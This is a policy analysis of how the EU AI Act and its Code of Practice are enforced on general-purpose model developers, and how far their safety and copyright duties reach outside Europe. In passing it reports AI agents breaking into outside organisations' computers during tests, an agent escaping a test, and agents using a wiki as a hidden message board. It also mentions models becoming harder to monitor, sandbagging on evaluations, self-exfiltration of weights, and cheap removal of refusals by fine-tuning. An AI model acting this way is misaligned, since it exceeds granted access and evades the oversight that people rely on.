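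2. Model evaluation. Under Article 92, the Commission can test a model itself or appoint outside experts to do it. It can require access through an API or to the source code. It may use this power if the documents don't settle whether a company complies, or to investigate a systemic risk.
3. Corrective order. Under Article 93, it can tell a company to meet a neglected duty or reduce a risk. It will usually discuss the problem with the company first, and it can make any promises the company offers binding.
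4. Restriction, withdrawal or recall. The same article lets the Commission limit a model's availability in the EU or remove it from the market.

Article 101 adds fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. The Commission can also fine companies for misleading it or refusing it access to a model.

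A withdrawal order is the Commission's harshest order, but it applies only in the EU. A developer that received one could keep selling the same model elsewhere, so the order might lead to two versions rather than one safer model. Fines, however, depend on worldwide turnover, so a company that earned 5% of its revenue in the EU could lose 60% of a year's EU revenue to one maximum fine. That is a strong reason to comply, but it could also be a reason to leave the EU market if compliance looked too difficult or uncertain.

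### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained its powers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, describes the Office's earlier approach as very cooperative. The requests showed that the Office now expected companies to have their documents ready, to have EU representatives in place, and to have signed the Code of Practice or found another way to comply. The Office asked providers of models with systemic risk further questions about their safety duties.

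Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, described the questions to Euractiv that week. Some were about how developers protect their models from theft by people or by AI. The Commission also asked how much access outside evaluators get, what companies do with safety advice from outsiders, and how they monitor the way a model is used after release.

The Commission sent copyright questions to more than 30 companies. Virkkunen said the questions went to developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered earlier informal questions. The Commission started with the failures that were easiest to prove. Anyone can check whether a summary is on a company's website, but it takes specialists to judge whether a company tested a model properly.

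The Commission didn't send questions to some large developers in August because it was already talking to them. By October it had sent binding requests to OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies, Virkkunen said in an interview reported in Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026). OpenAI had disclosed that during tests that summer its models broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Anthropic had disclosed that its models broke into the computers of three organisations, also during tests that summer.

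In November the Commission asked both companies for more information. According to a report summarised by Uuk, it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that the newest models were becoming harder to monitor.

Bloomberg then reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them in December or delay them until January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that the Commission had only sent requests and was still assessing the answers.

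### Whether the Act covers accidents during testing

The case against OpenAI and Anthropic may fail because of the Act's exemption for research and testing. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that it was "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent's escape from a test as putting the agent into service. Euronews first reported the dispute in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

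An anonymous Commission official replied that the Commission would not police the testing phase. But if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as the official said had happened with Hugging Face, "then the AI Act becomes enforceable". The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. People interviewed by Bloomberg said it could also be argued that the incidents show a failure to assess risks properly during internal research.

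The answer matters for the Brussels Effect because a developer tests a model before deciding which version to sell where, so it can't easily make the tests more secure for Europeans than for Americans. If the Commission wins, developers will have to improve safeguards that protect people everywhere, even if they later sell two versions. If Scannell is right, EU law will affect this testing only indirectly, through what developers must document before a release.

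### Whether companies should expect enforcement

The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when the enforcement powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). That is about one for each company that received copyright questions. The companies know far more about their own models than the officials do. They also release new models within months, so an investigation could easily continue after the model that prompted it has been replaced.

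Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post, according to 高. OpenAI did send the Commission an incident report about another episode, in which its agents used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board, but the Commission would not say when the report arrived. Cornelißen cites reporting that OpenAI's leaders had known about that episode for weeks before the company publicly confirmed it in September.

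The thirty-six staff can rely on others to find some problems. Mätzler notes that the AI Office has opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on others' models. An employee who reveals that a company skipped a test may be more useful to the Office than ten more inspectors. Mätzler also notes that the Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing. According to Cornelißen, ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by September and was testing both.

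Political pressure could weaken enforcement even if the Office has enough staff. In February 2025 Trump signed a memorandum threatening tariffs against governments that imposed fines he considered unfair on American companies. In April the US mission to the EU wrote to the Commission to oppose the Code of Practice, according to Bloomberg. In August Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports over other countries' digital rules. In December the State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who oversaw much of the EU's technology policy, from entering the United States.

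The Commission could give way to such pressure without any change to the Act, by taking longer to assess an answer or accepting a weak promise. The Act allows the Commission to impose fines but doesn't require it to. An outsider would have trouble telling political caution from careful legal work.

The Commission denies that the law exists only on paper. In September its spokesperson Thomas Regnier told developers to get their "house in order" and said that the Act was "fully enforced" and that the Commission could restrict or even recall models in extreme cases. According to Cornelißen, this was the first time the Commission had publicly mentioned recalls in connection with particular incidents.

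The Commission's actions that autumn support part of this reply. It used its new powers within a month and questioned two of America's most prominent AI companies despite the threats from Washington. The incidents may also have made enforcement politically easier. Bot Mutiny notes that the US Federal Trade Commission has opened its own investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic, so the American government would find it harder to present European questions as an attack on American business.

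But the Commission hadn't announced a formal investigation by 6 December 2026, and asking questions carries little political risk. A fine or a restriction on a leading model would be much better evidence that the Commission can withstand American pressure. Until then, developers have good reason to expect the AI Office to notice missing documents, but less reason to expect it to discover that a safety test was superficial.

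### How weak enforcement leads to paper compliance

A regulator that reads documents but rarely tests models encourages companies to improve their documents. Suppose thorough testing of a model costs €40 million, while a report that merely looks thorough costs €2 million. The company with a €20 billion turnover would save €38 million by choosing the report, but risk the maximum fine of €600 million. If it cared only about money, it would test properly if it thought the chance of that fine was above about 6%. If it expected a fine of only €60 million, the chance would have to be above about 63%.

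These numbers are invented, and they leave out lawsuits, bad publicity, the damage an unsafe model might do to its own developer, and the possibility that the company's engineers want to test the model properly. But they show why a high legal maximum is not enough. A company also considers how likely the AI Office is to discover a failure and how much of the maximum it would be willing to impose.

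In an open letter to EU leaders, the think tank The Future Society, two other organisations and the computer scientist Stuart Russell argued that the most demanding duties rely on what companies declare about themselves, as Uuk reports. The threat of a fine for misleading answers helps only if someone can tell which answers are misleading. The signatories asked the EU to build the capacity to verify companies' declarations, including how much compute a company used and how its models performed in tests.

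Compliance that changes only a developer's paperwork has almost no effect outside Europe. If a developer writes a longer report for EU regulators but leaves the model's weights and filters alone, users in Brazil get the same model they would have gotten anyway. The report might still help Brazilian researchers or regulators, but only if it is published.

Testing by the regulator could lead a developer to change its model. If officials found that a model helped users plan cyberattacks, the developer would have to alter its training or add a filter, and could then decide whether to give customers outside the EU the safer version. The Commission's power to evaluate models may therefore do more to spread EU safety rules than its power to demand documents.

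## Sorting the duties by what each one changes

The AI Act's duties can change a company's procedures, the model's weights, the safeguards around the model, or only what the company offers in the EU. A user in Ohio won't notice if a developer appoints a representative in Brussels. But if the developer trains its model to refuse questions about nerve agents, the model will refuse them in Ohio too, unless the developer makes a separate version that answers them.

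Articles 53 to 55 state the duties briefly, and the Code of Practice, written by independent experts, describes how a company can meet them. The code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. According to the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, any provider can use the transparency and copyright chapters, while the safety chapter matters only to the few companies whose models carry systemic risk. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) cautions that following the safety chapter is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so the Commission could still find that a company which follows it has broken the Act.

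### Duties for every general-purpose model

A provider must write technical documentation for its model and keep it up to date. The European Commission's *Article 53* page lists the minimum content, which includes the training and testing processes and the evaluation results. The provider gives these documents to the AI Office only on request.

The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, which accompanies the code, asks for the number of parameters, the compute and energy used in training, the sources of the data and the reasons for the main design choices. The recommended length is 20 words for the model's architecture and 400 for the training process. One field asks for any methods the developer used to deal with bias in the data, so a developer that used none can say so and still complete the form.

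A developer could fill in this form without changing the model. The form also has fields for the dates of the model's first release anywhere and its EU release, so the AI Office can see how much later the EU release came.

Companies that build products on the model get a shorter set of information without having to ask. It covers the model's intended uses, the inputs it accepts, the software it needs and the types of data used to develop it. If a company needs more information to understand the model's limits or comply with the Act, the developer should normally reply within 14 days, under the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter*. The developer must also keep old versions of its documentation until ten years after the model's EU launch.

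A developer could share this information only with customers who sell in the EU, but it would gain little by doing so. Most developers already publish technical pages for all their customers, and a customer outside the EU may need the information later, for example if an American hospital software firm starts selling in France. This duty will probably spread because sharing the information is easier than withholding it. A Brazilian company could then learn that a model handles Portuguese medical terms badly, but the disclosure itself would not improve the model.

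Most foreign developers must appoint an EU representative, who checks that the documentation exists and that the developer has met its other duties, keeps a copy of the documentation for ten years and answers the AI Office's questions. Under Article 54, in the Future of Life Institute's copy, representatives must also resign and tell the AI Office why if they have reason to think that the developer is breaking the rules. This gives one more person a reason to read the documents carefully, but the duty to appoint a representative otherwise has no effect outside the EU.

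Article 53 also requires a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data, which can affect what the model is trained on.

### Duties that begin before training

Providers of models with systemic risk have to start much earlier. The European Commission expects them to estimate a model's training compute before the large pre-training run begins. Once a provider knows that the model will pass 10^25 FLOP, it has two weeks to notify the Commission. A signatory of the code then has four weeks to approve its safety framework, and must also do so at least two weeks before launch.

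Suppose a developer settles its training plan on 1 March and launches the model in the EU on 1 September. It notifies the Commission by 15 March and approves its framework by 12 April. It sends the AI Office a full model report by 1 September, or up to 15 business days later if it has already sent an interim report and the AI Office believes it is acting in good faith. If the model is still among the developer's most capable the following March, the developer normally sends an updated report.

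These dates require a company that intends to sell in Europe to deal with the EU rules while it can still change the training run. That makes it easier to build one compliant model from the start, but it also gives a company that dislikes the rules time to plan a second model.

#### Testing the model

The code adds much detail to the Act's testing duty, and the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces it in full. Testers must try as hard as a real attacker would to draw out dangerous abilities, and must guard against a model deliberately doing badly on a test. For most risks, the code treats 20 business days as enough time to prepare, run and analyse the tests.

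A developer must normally also bring in outside evaluators. It doesn't need them if the new model is no riskier than one it has already assessed, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified. After launch, it must give some independent researchers free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. It usually can't hold back their findings for more than 30 business days.

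Testing changes the developer's procedures and not the model's weights, but the results apply wherever those weights run. If an evaluator in Paris finds that a model can plan an attack on a water system, the model can do the same in Texas. Once the developer knows this, it may find it hard to justify ignoring the finding in Texas. If the evaluator publishes the finding, people in Texas can read it too.

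#### Deciding whether the risk is acceptable

Under the code, developers must always assess four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
- humans losing control of a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- manipulation of large populations or of people who make important decisions

Developers also look for other systemic risks. For each of the four, they define measurable levels of capability and decide in advance what safeguards each level would need. They must leave a safety margin, because tests can miss abilities and users can get around safeguards. If the risk is unacceptable, they may not go ahead with developing, selling or using the model until they have reduced it.

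The developer chooses how to reduce the risk. The code's examples include removing dangerous material from the training data, training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering inputs and outputs, and limiting access to customers the developer has vetted. Some of these measures would be much easier to confine to Europe than others. A developer would need an early fork to restore material it removed before pre-training, and a late fork, with different fine-tuning for America, to undo trained refusals. It could turn off a filter for Americans with a setting.

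So the duty most likely to change what a model does also lets the developer choose a method it can easily limit to the EU, such as filters. A developer that wants a separate American version therefore has a reason to prefer filters over cleaner training data, even if cleaner data would work better.

#### Reporting accidents and running the company

When a serious incident occurs, a signatory's first report must describe the harm, the chain of events and the company's response. The company follows this with an analysis of the cause. It sends updates at least every four weeks until it has dealt with the incident, then a final report within 60 days. It is also supposed to watch police reports, the press and social media for incidents that nobody has reported to it. The European Commission counts it as a serious incident when a model copies its own weights out of secure storage.

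The code sets no geographical limit on this duty. If a model contributed to a death in Ohio, a signatory that took the text literally would report it to the AI Office within ten days. The Commission may be less interested in such cases, since in November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic where incidents had affected the EU. A developer could report only the European cases, but it could hardly avoid investigating the others, because they would involve the same logs and engineers, and often the same cause.

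The safety chapter also covers how a company divides up responsibility. A large company can comply by having a board committee oversee these risks and making one senior executive responsible for monitoring them. That executive can't also run research or product development. The code encourages companies to tell staff every year about their whistleblower protections. A company has one board and usually one head of research, so it would be hard to do any of this only for Europe. The effect on model safety depends on how the committee handles risks when a launch date is close.

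### A report, a set of weights and a filter

Three cases show how differently the safety duties can affect people outside the EU. In each, a developer sells the same underlying model in Germany and Brazil, and tests have shown that the model can give useful advice on growing a dangerous virus.

#### The report that goes to Brussels

The developer describes the tests in its report to the AI Office and explains why it considers the risk acceptable. The report includes at least five randomly chosen examples of the model's answers from each relevant test. The AI Office must keep the report confidential, and nothing changes for Brazilian users.

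People anywhere could read a published summary, but if it described a filter that ran only on requests from Europe, readers in Brazil would learn about a protection they did not have. A count of published safety reports can therefore overstate how far EU rules have spread.

#### The weights in the data centre

Developers must also protect their models' weights from theft. Under the code, they must defend against at least outside criminals comparable to ten experienced hackers with several months, up to €1 million and no existing access to the company. They must consider threats from their own staff and from the model itself too. The code's measures include a register of every device that holds the weights, encryption, background checks on employees with access, and isolated computing environments to keep a model from copying itself elsewhere.

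These security measures can't work if the developer applies them only in Europe. If it guarded its copy of the model in Frankfurt but neglected the one in Virginia, a thief could steal the Virginia copy and use it to attack a hospital in Frankfurt. Securing both copies also protects people outside the EU, such as Brazilians.

However, the duty ends when the developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them. A model is also exempt if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights are already available for download. Leading developers already have a strong commercial reason to protect their weights, so the EU can take credit only for the security they add because of the Act.

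#### The filter that only Europeans meet

The developer could send requests from Germany through a second program that refuses questions about growing viruses, and send requests from Brazil straight to the model, which would answer those questions.

This probably would not satisfy the Act. Article 55, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, requires developers to assess and reduce risks "at Union level". A virus released in Recife could reach Lisbon within days. A user in Lisbon could also use a VPN to appear to be in Recife, and the code requires safeguards that withstand attempts to defeat them.

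A regional filter makes more sense where the user is also the person at risk. If a chatbot might encourage vulnerable users to harm themselves, a filter on European conversations protects most of the Europeans at risk. The developer could leave the filter off in Brazil without endangering anyone in the EU. EU rules against weapons and cyberattacks are therefore more likely to protect people elsewhere than rules that protect users from the chatbots they use.

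The table applies the same reasoning to each duty. Its last column assumes that the company uses the same weights inside and outside the EU.

| Duty | What the developer must do | When | What it changes | Can the developer meet it for the EU alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Describe the model, its training and its tests | By launch, then keep it current | Procedures | Yes |
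| Information for companies building on the model | Explain its uses, limits and technical needs | By launch; normally 14 days for further questions | Procedures | Yes, but there is little reason to withhold it elsewhere |
| EU representative | Appoint someone to check documents and answer the AI Office | Before launch | EU offer only | Yes |
| Notification | Tell the Commission that the model will pass the threshold | Within two weeks | Procedures | Yes |
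| Model evaluation | Test for dangerous abilities, normally with outside evaluators | Before launch and after important changes | Procedures | No, the results apply to the weights everywhere |
| Risk assessment | Judge whether the risks are acceptable | From development until withdrawal | Procedures | Mostly no, because harm can cross borders |
| Risk mitigation | Reduce unacceptable risks | Before going ahead, and again as risks change | Weights, safeguards or offer, as the developer chooses | Sometimes, if the user is the person at risk |
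| Incident reporting | Investigate and report serious harm | First report within 2 to 15 days | Procedures | The reports perhaps, the investigations hardly |
| Cybersecurity | Protect the weights from theft | Until the developer publishes or deletes them | Procedures and safeguards | No |

### Whether a second version escapes the duties

The Commission treats a provider's versions from one pre-training run as a single model, because developers distil, compress and merge their models so often that it is hard to tell them apart. This makes it harder for a developer to avoid the safety duties outside Europe by splitting off a separate version after pre-training.

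Even heavy fine-tuning doesn't change this. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), the one-third compute threshold for modifications applies only to other companies. The original developer could spend half as much compute on its American version as on pre-training, and the Commission would still treat both versions as one model.

The code's glossary supports the same conclusion. When a signatory assesses risk, "model" covers all the versions that together create the risk, including the most advanced versions, the same versions with few or no safeguards, and widely used versions. An unfiltered American version of a leading chatbot would probably fit all three descriptions. In its report, the developer must also describe the versions in use and how their safeguards differ, so it would have to tell the AI Office about the American version.

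A late fork would therefore save the developer very little work:

- It would still need technical documentation, and a second version would add to it.
- Its tests would still have to cover the strongest version with the fewest safeguards, which might well be the American one.
- It would have to protect both sets of weights, since either could be dangerous in a thief's hands.
- It would still have to investigate incidents, because it couldn't know beforehand whether the cause lay in the fine-tuning or in the network that both versions share.

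What it could avoid is applying some safeguards to customers outside the EU, and the Commission might object to that too.

The developer's lawyers could reasonably reply that the Act covers models on the EU market, and no customer in the EU can buy the American version. They could add that a glossary in a voluntary code can't extend the law, that the guidelines aren't binding, and that the Act refers to risks to the Union rather than to the world. This argument is fairly convincing when the concern is how a chatbot talks to its users. It is much weaker for a version that helps its users break into computers, because the computers may be in Europe. The dispute may depend more on the facts of each risk than on the definition of a model.

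#### Excluding the EU by contract

A contract clause excluding the EU can keep a model out of the Act's reach when it covers every version. It may not work for one version if the developer sells another version from the same pre-training run in Europe. If the two count as one model, selling the European version puts that model on the EU market, even if the contract for the American version excludes the EU.

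The exclusion works better for companies that keep their best model out of Europe. A developer could sell its largest model only in America and offer Europeans a smaller one pre-trained separately. Because these would be two separate models, the EU duties would apply only to the smaller one. Europeans would get a weaker product, and Americans using the stronger one would get no benefit from the EU rules.

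Distillation is a harder case. A developer could train a small model for Europe to imitate its large American one, and keep the small model below the threshold for systemic risk. The Commission cites distillation as one reason it defines a model broadly, so it could argue that the small model is part of the large one's life cycle. The guidelines don't say how far that argument goes, so a developer that built its European business on such a model would be taking a risk.

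#### Letting another company make the changes

A developer can't get around the rule by having another company make the American version on its behalf, because the Commission treats those changes as the developer's own. The Commission decides case by case whether the other company is acting on the developer's behalf, and one important factor is who controls the weights. A customer that fine-tunes a model through the developer's API, for example, usually never holds the weights.

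An independent company has more freedom. If the original model took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train, another company could normally use up to 10^25 FLOP to modify it without becoming a provider. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the limit for a model with systemic risk is a third of the legal threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

Removing a model's refusals takes far less compute than that. A small American firm could therefore strip the safeguards from a model with downloadable weights without taking on a provider's duties under this test. The original developer would still have to account for this in its risk assessment, because safeguards under the code should withstand fine-tuning attacks. That pushes developers of models with public weights to build safeguards into the model itself, for example by using cleaner training data. Those safeguards would reach every country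 along with the weights.

An early fork remains the clearest way to avoid the duties, as long as the developer never offers the second model in the EU. The rules would probably still have some effect on that model, because the same security team would guard it, the same evaluators might test it, and the same board committee would hear about it.

### Who signed the code

As of September 2026, the European Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Cohere and the French developer Mistral AI. Many of the others are smaller European firms, such as Aleph Alpha, Almawave and Black Forest Labs. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Euronews reported that about 26 companies were among the first to sign in August 2025 (Kroet, 2025). The Commission doesn't explain why its later list is shorter.

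Meta, which makes the Llama models, had already announced it would not sign the code, as Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) notes. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list of signatories either.

A company that refuses to sign the code still has the same legal duties. The European Commission expects it to explain how it meets them, for example by comparing its measures with the code's point by point. It may also face more requests for information and access to its models. Meta therefore has to deal with the code's contents in some form, although it has more room to argue that another method is just as good. xAI has to make the same case for transparency and copyright.

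The code may matter outside Europe even where the Act gives companies no reason to follow it. In a statement published with the safety chapter, its chairs called it the best framework of its kind in the world and hoped it could be a starting point for global standards. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested that the chapter might indicate which practices will shape expectations worldwide. The code would then spread through professional norms, which could influence even developers that would save money by ignoring it outside the EU. But a company's signature is weak evidence that this has happened. OpenAI and Google promised the Commission that they would follow the code to meet their EU duties, which doesn't commit them to the same safeguards in other countries.

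xAI's choice suggests which duties companies find hardest to accept. The safety chapter is by far the most demanding in testing, security and reporting, and xAI signed it. It rejected the rest as harmful to innovation and singled out the copyright rules as overreach. Those rules affect which data a developer may use to train a model, and a developer can't change that afterwards with a regional setting.

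## Copyright rules on training data and the case for a separate EU model

A filter can stop a finished model from printing a song's lyrics, but the developer can't readily remove what the model learned from them. If EU law barred developers from training on certain works, they would have to leave those works out before pre-training.

Copyright is the best test of whether the Act could force developers to make separate models at the training stage. If the copyright rule is strict, a developer could either train one model without the barred works and sell it everywhere, or train a second model with those works for customers outside the EU. With a single model, a German publisher's restrictions would also affect the product sold in the United States. But lawyers disagree about how strict the rule is.

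### The right to opt out of training

EU copyright law gives authors and publishers the exclusive right to copy their works, and a developer makes a copy whenever it downloads a text for training. A 2019 EU directive makes an exception for text and data mining, which means automated analysis of works for patterns, trends and other information. Under Article 4, anyone, including a company, may copy works for this purpose if they have lawful access to them and the owner has not opted out. Owners of works on the internet should opt out in a machine-readable form. Lawyers call opting out "reserving one's rights", and a work whose owner has opted out is a "reserved work".

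The EU adopted the directive three years before ChatGPT appeared, and lawyers have since argued about whether it covers generative AI. The European Copyright Society (2025), a group of copyright scholars, thought the exception could apply to some steps of training, but certainly not to the whole process from building a dataset to generating an answer.

Websites usually opt out through robots.txt, a file that lists which pages automated crawlers should skip. A newspaper can use it to admit Google's search crawler and turn away OpenAI's training crawler, but the newspaper needs to know each crawler's name. On 30 October 2026, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI said that they would all read one shared entry in the file as an opt-out from training, though none had yet begun to do so. An Anthropic engineer wrote the draft standard for this entry, according to *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour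 one AI training opt-out* (Sasson, 2026). Publishers will still depend on the companies to keep their word, as *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) points out.

A newspaper in Ohio can use the shared entry as easily as one in Munich. If developers honour it for every website, the EU's opt-out will in practice extend to countries whose laws have nothing like it. EU law would be only part of the reason, because publishers in many countries have also sued developers or blocked their crawlers.

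The Commission could still choose an opt-out method more specific to the EU. In October, Creative Commons asked it in *Key Issues* (2026) for an agreed standard and an EU register of opt-outs, complaining that developers ignore existing tools such as robots.txt. Writing for a technology industry group, Wham (2026) opposed opt-out methods imposed by the Commission in *Copyright & AI* and preferred international standards. A developer would find it easier to limit the effect of an EU register to Europe than that of a signal on a website. It could choose to check the register only when assembling data for a European model, but its crawler receives the website's signal before the developer has decided which model will use the page.

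### What the AI Act adds

Article 53 requires every provider to have a policy setting out how it will comply with EU copyright law, including how it will use state-of-the-art technology to identify and respect opt-outs.

Under the AI Office's template for the public summary of training data, developers disclose the types and approximate amount of data, the main public datasets, and whether they used licensed, synthetic or customer data. For scraped data, they name their crawlers, say when the pages were collected, and list the top 10% of web domains by the amount of content taken. Smaller companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. A novelist can learn from the summary that a developer scraped a particular website, but not whether it copied a particular novel.

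A developer that trains one model for all its markets can't keep this information in Europe. An author in Ohio can read the summary online and use it in an American lawsuit. That gives the developer a reason to write the summary vaguely, and perhaps a small reason to train a separate American model that it wouldn't describe.

The Code of Practice's copyright chapter turns the policy into five measures. A signatory agrees to:

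- write its copyright policy down in one document and make someone responsible for it
- keep its crawlers from getting around paywalls, and exclude websites that European courts or authorities have recognised as persistent, commercial-scale infringers
- obey robots.txt and other widely used machine-readable opt-outs
- take steps to stop its model from reproducing protected works in its answers, and forbid users to infringe copyright with it
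- give authors and publishers a contact and a way to complain

The measures on paywalls and opt-outs apply to crawlers that the signatory runs or that others run on its behalf. They don't clearly apply to datasets that someone else has already compiled and put online. This is a large gap because many developers use such datasets.

Under Recital 108, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 108*, the AI Office is to monitor whether a provider has a copyright policy and a summary of its training data, without assessing individual works. The recital also leaves copyright enforcement unchanged, so an author who objects to a particular copy still has to sue in a national court. A developer could therefore face a fine from the Commission over its policy and separate lawsuits over its copying.

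### Whether the rules reach training in America

Most leading developers train their models outside the EU. The European Commission's *Recital 106* page states that the provider should comply "regardless of the jurisdiction in which the copyright-relevant acts" behind the training take place. The aim is to prevent a company from gaining an advantage in the EU by training its model somewhere with weaker copyright rules. The law firm Freshfields describes this as an attempt to avoid a "race to the bottom".

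A recital explains the purpose of an EU law, and the articles after it contain the duties. It is disputed whether this recital can have the effect it appears to have.

Those who doubt it start from the principle that copyright is territorial. Quintais (2025), in *Copyright, the AI Act and Extraterritoriality*, explains that an activity such as training a model is governed mainly by the copyright law of the place where it happens. Poesen (2025), in *Which Country’s Copyright Law Governs the Training and Development of Generative AI*, reaches the same principle through the EU's rules on which country's law applies to a dispute. A company that copies a French novel onto a server in Virginia has copied it in America, so it has not broken French copyright law.

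The argument also relies on the wording of Article 53, which requires a policy to comply with EU copyright law. If that law doesn't apply to the copy in Virginia, a policy can fully comply with it without mentioning the copy. The Court of Justice has long held that recitals have no binding force of their own and can't override a law's articles. Legislators could have written an article banning models trained abroad on reserved works if they had wanted to. In MLex's *If EU copyright and AI rules conflict over territoriality can a fix* (2025), Quintais said the recital brought more confusion than clarity.

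The best reply is that the Act can leave copyright law alone and still set conditions for selling a product in Europe. The EU often sets such conditions on what happens in foreign factories and laboratories. For example, it bans the sale of cosmetics tested on animals, even if the tests took place outside the EU. Article 53 covers foreign providers, most of which train their models abroad, and a copyright duty limited to copying inside the EU would require almost nothing of them. On this view, the recital settles an ambiguity in the article and doesn't contradict it. Before the Act was final, the Canadian lawyer Sookman (2024) described the view that the recital extended EU copyright rules to foreign training.

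Both sides can be partly right, because they are talking about different remedies. A French novelist probably can't sue under French law over a copy made in Virginia, but the Commission might still fine the company if its policy ignored opt-outs when training there. The comparison with cosmetics supports such a fine better than it supports a ban on the model. The articles of the cosmetics law ban animal testing, while no article of the AI Act forbids the sale of a model because of the works in its training data.

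### What the duty might require

Article 53 could require developers to have a copyright policy, to respect opt-outs when collecting new data, or to keep models trained on works whose rightsholders have opted out off the EU market. Whether a developer would consider a separate EU model depends on which of these the article requires.

#### Only a policy

If the Act requires only a copyright policy, the developer's best response is to write one. The policy could promise to respect opt-outs wherever EU copyright law applies, while the developer crawls and trains in America. The developer would not need a second dataset or any change to its model.

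This interpretation is consistent with the territoriality of copyright, but it leaves Recital 106 with little effect. A company that openly adopted it would also risk becoming the Commission's test case.

#### Respect for opt-outs in new crawling

If the Act requires developers to respect opt-outs when they crawl the web, respecting them everywhere is probably the cheapest way to comply. A crawler collects a page once, and the developer may use it in several models over the following years. To ignore European opt-outs for American customers, the company would have to collect the opted-out pages separately, store them apart and pre-train a second model that included them. Gaining a few more news articles would hardly justify the expense of a second model.

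The Code supports this interpretation, because its opt-out measure is about crawling. The interpretation also limits what publishers gain, since a newspaper that opts out in November 2026 doesn't remove its older articles from datasets that developers already hold. Those datasets become more valuable as more websites opt out. Developers can also license the reserved works they want most. A worldwide licence lets a developer use those works in a single model, which makes a separate EU model less attractive.

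#### No sale of models trained on reserved works

The strictest interpretation would bar a model from the EU if its developer had trained it on reserved works, wherever the training took place. The ban would cover old datasets as well as new crawls, and it might also cover copies on other people's websites. For example, if a newspaper opts out and a reader pastes one of its articles into a forum that hasn't opted out, a crawler that obeys the forum's robots.txt will still collect the article, and the developer would have used a reserved work.

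A developer would then have a serious reason to consider two models. In a hypothetical case, a second model costs €500 million. If leaving out the reserved works reduced profit outside Europe by €200 million, the developer would sell the weaker model everywhere. If it reduced profit by €800 million, the developer would train two. The choice depends on how much worse the model becomes without those works.

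A developer might also save money by splitting the versions after pre-training, because adding texts to a model is much easier than removing them. The company could pre-train a network on permitted works alone, sell that version in Europe, and train a copy further on the reserved works for other markets. It would then pay for one full pre-training run and a shorter second stage. The Commission would count the two versions as one model, and it might argue that this model had been trained on reserved works. The developer could reply that the weights it sold in Europe were trained only on permitted works.

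The Commission is unlikely to adopt the strictest interpretation under the current Act. To apply it, the Commission would need to know which works were in the training data, but under Recital 108 the AI Office is not supposed to check them one by one. It also has no list of reserved works to compare them with. A court or a future copyright law could still move toward that interpretation, so a developer planning next year's training run can't ignore it.

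### What the courts have decided

No court has yet ruled on whether Article 53 covers training abroad. The main cases apply ordinary copyright law, but they affect how much a developer could gain from keeping separate datasets.

#### GEMA v OpenAI

GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters and music publishers, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known songs, including Kristina Bach's "Atemlos" and Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer". The case concerned GPT-4 and GPT-4o, according to Conventus Law's *Germany*. GEMA gave ChatGPT simple prompts, such as a request for the chorus of "Atemlos", and the answers closely matched the originals.

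On 11 November 2025, the Munich Regional Court largely ruled for GEMA in its case against OpenAI over song lyrics. The court held that the lyrics were fixed in the models' weights and that this was a form of copying (European Audiovisual Observatory, 2026). The exception for text and data mining didn't cover such memorisation, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT*. The court also held OpenAI, not its users, responsible for the infringing answers. The ruling is not final, as Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the case as pending at Munich's Higher Regional Court.

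If higher courts agree, training in America won't fully protect a developer, because storing the model's weights on a server in Frankfurt would also mean storing a copy of the lyrics there. But the ruling concerns works a model has memorised, which are a small share of those it was trained on. Models are most likely to memorise texts that appear many times in the data, as popular lyrics do. Filtering the model's answers wouldn't be enough, since the court objected to the copies in the weights too, but a developer could remove duplicates from the data, license the lyrics or train the model in ways that reduce memorisation. It could do any of these for all its customers at once, at much lower cost than training a second model.

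#### Getty Images v Stability AI

A week earlier, the High Court in London reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Getty Images, a photo agency, accused Stability AI of using its photographs to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. During the trial, Getty dropped its main claim about training because it had no evidence that the training had taken place in Britain. It argued instead that the finished model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country.

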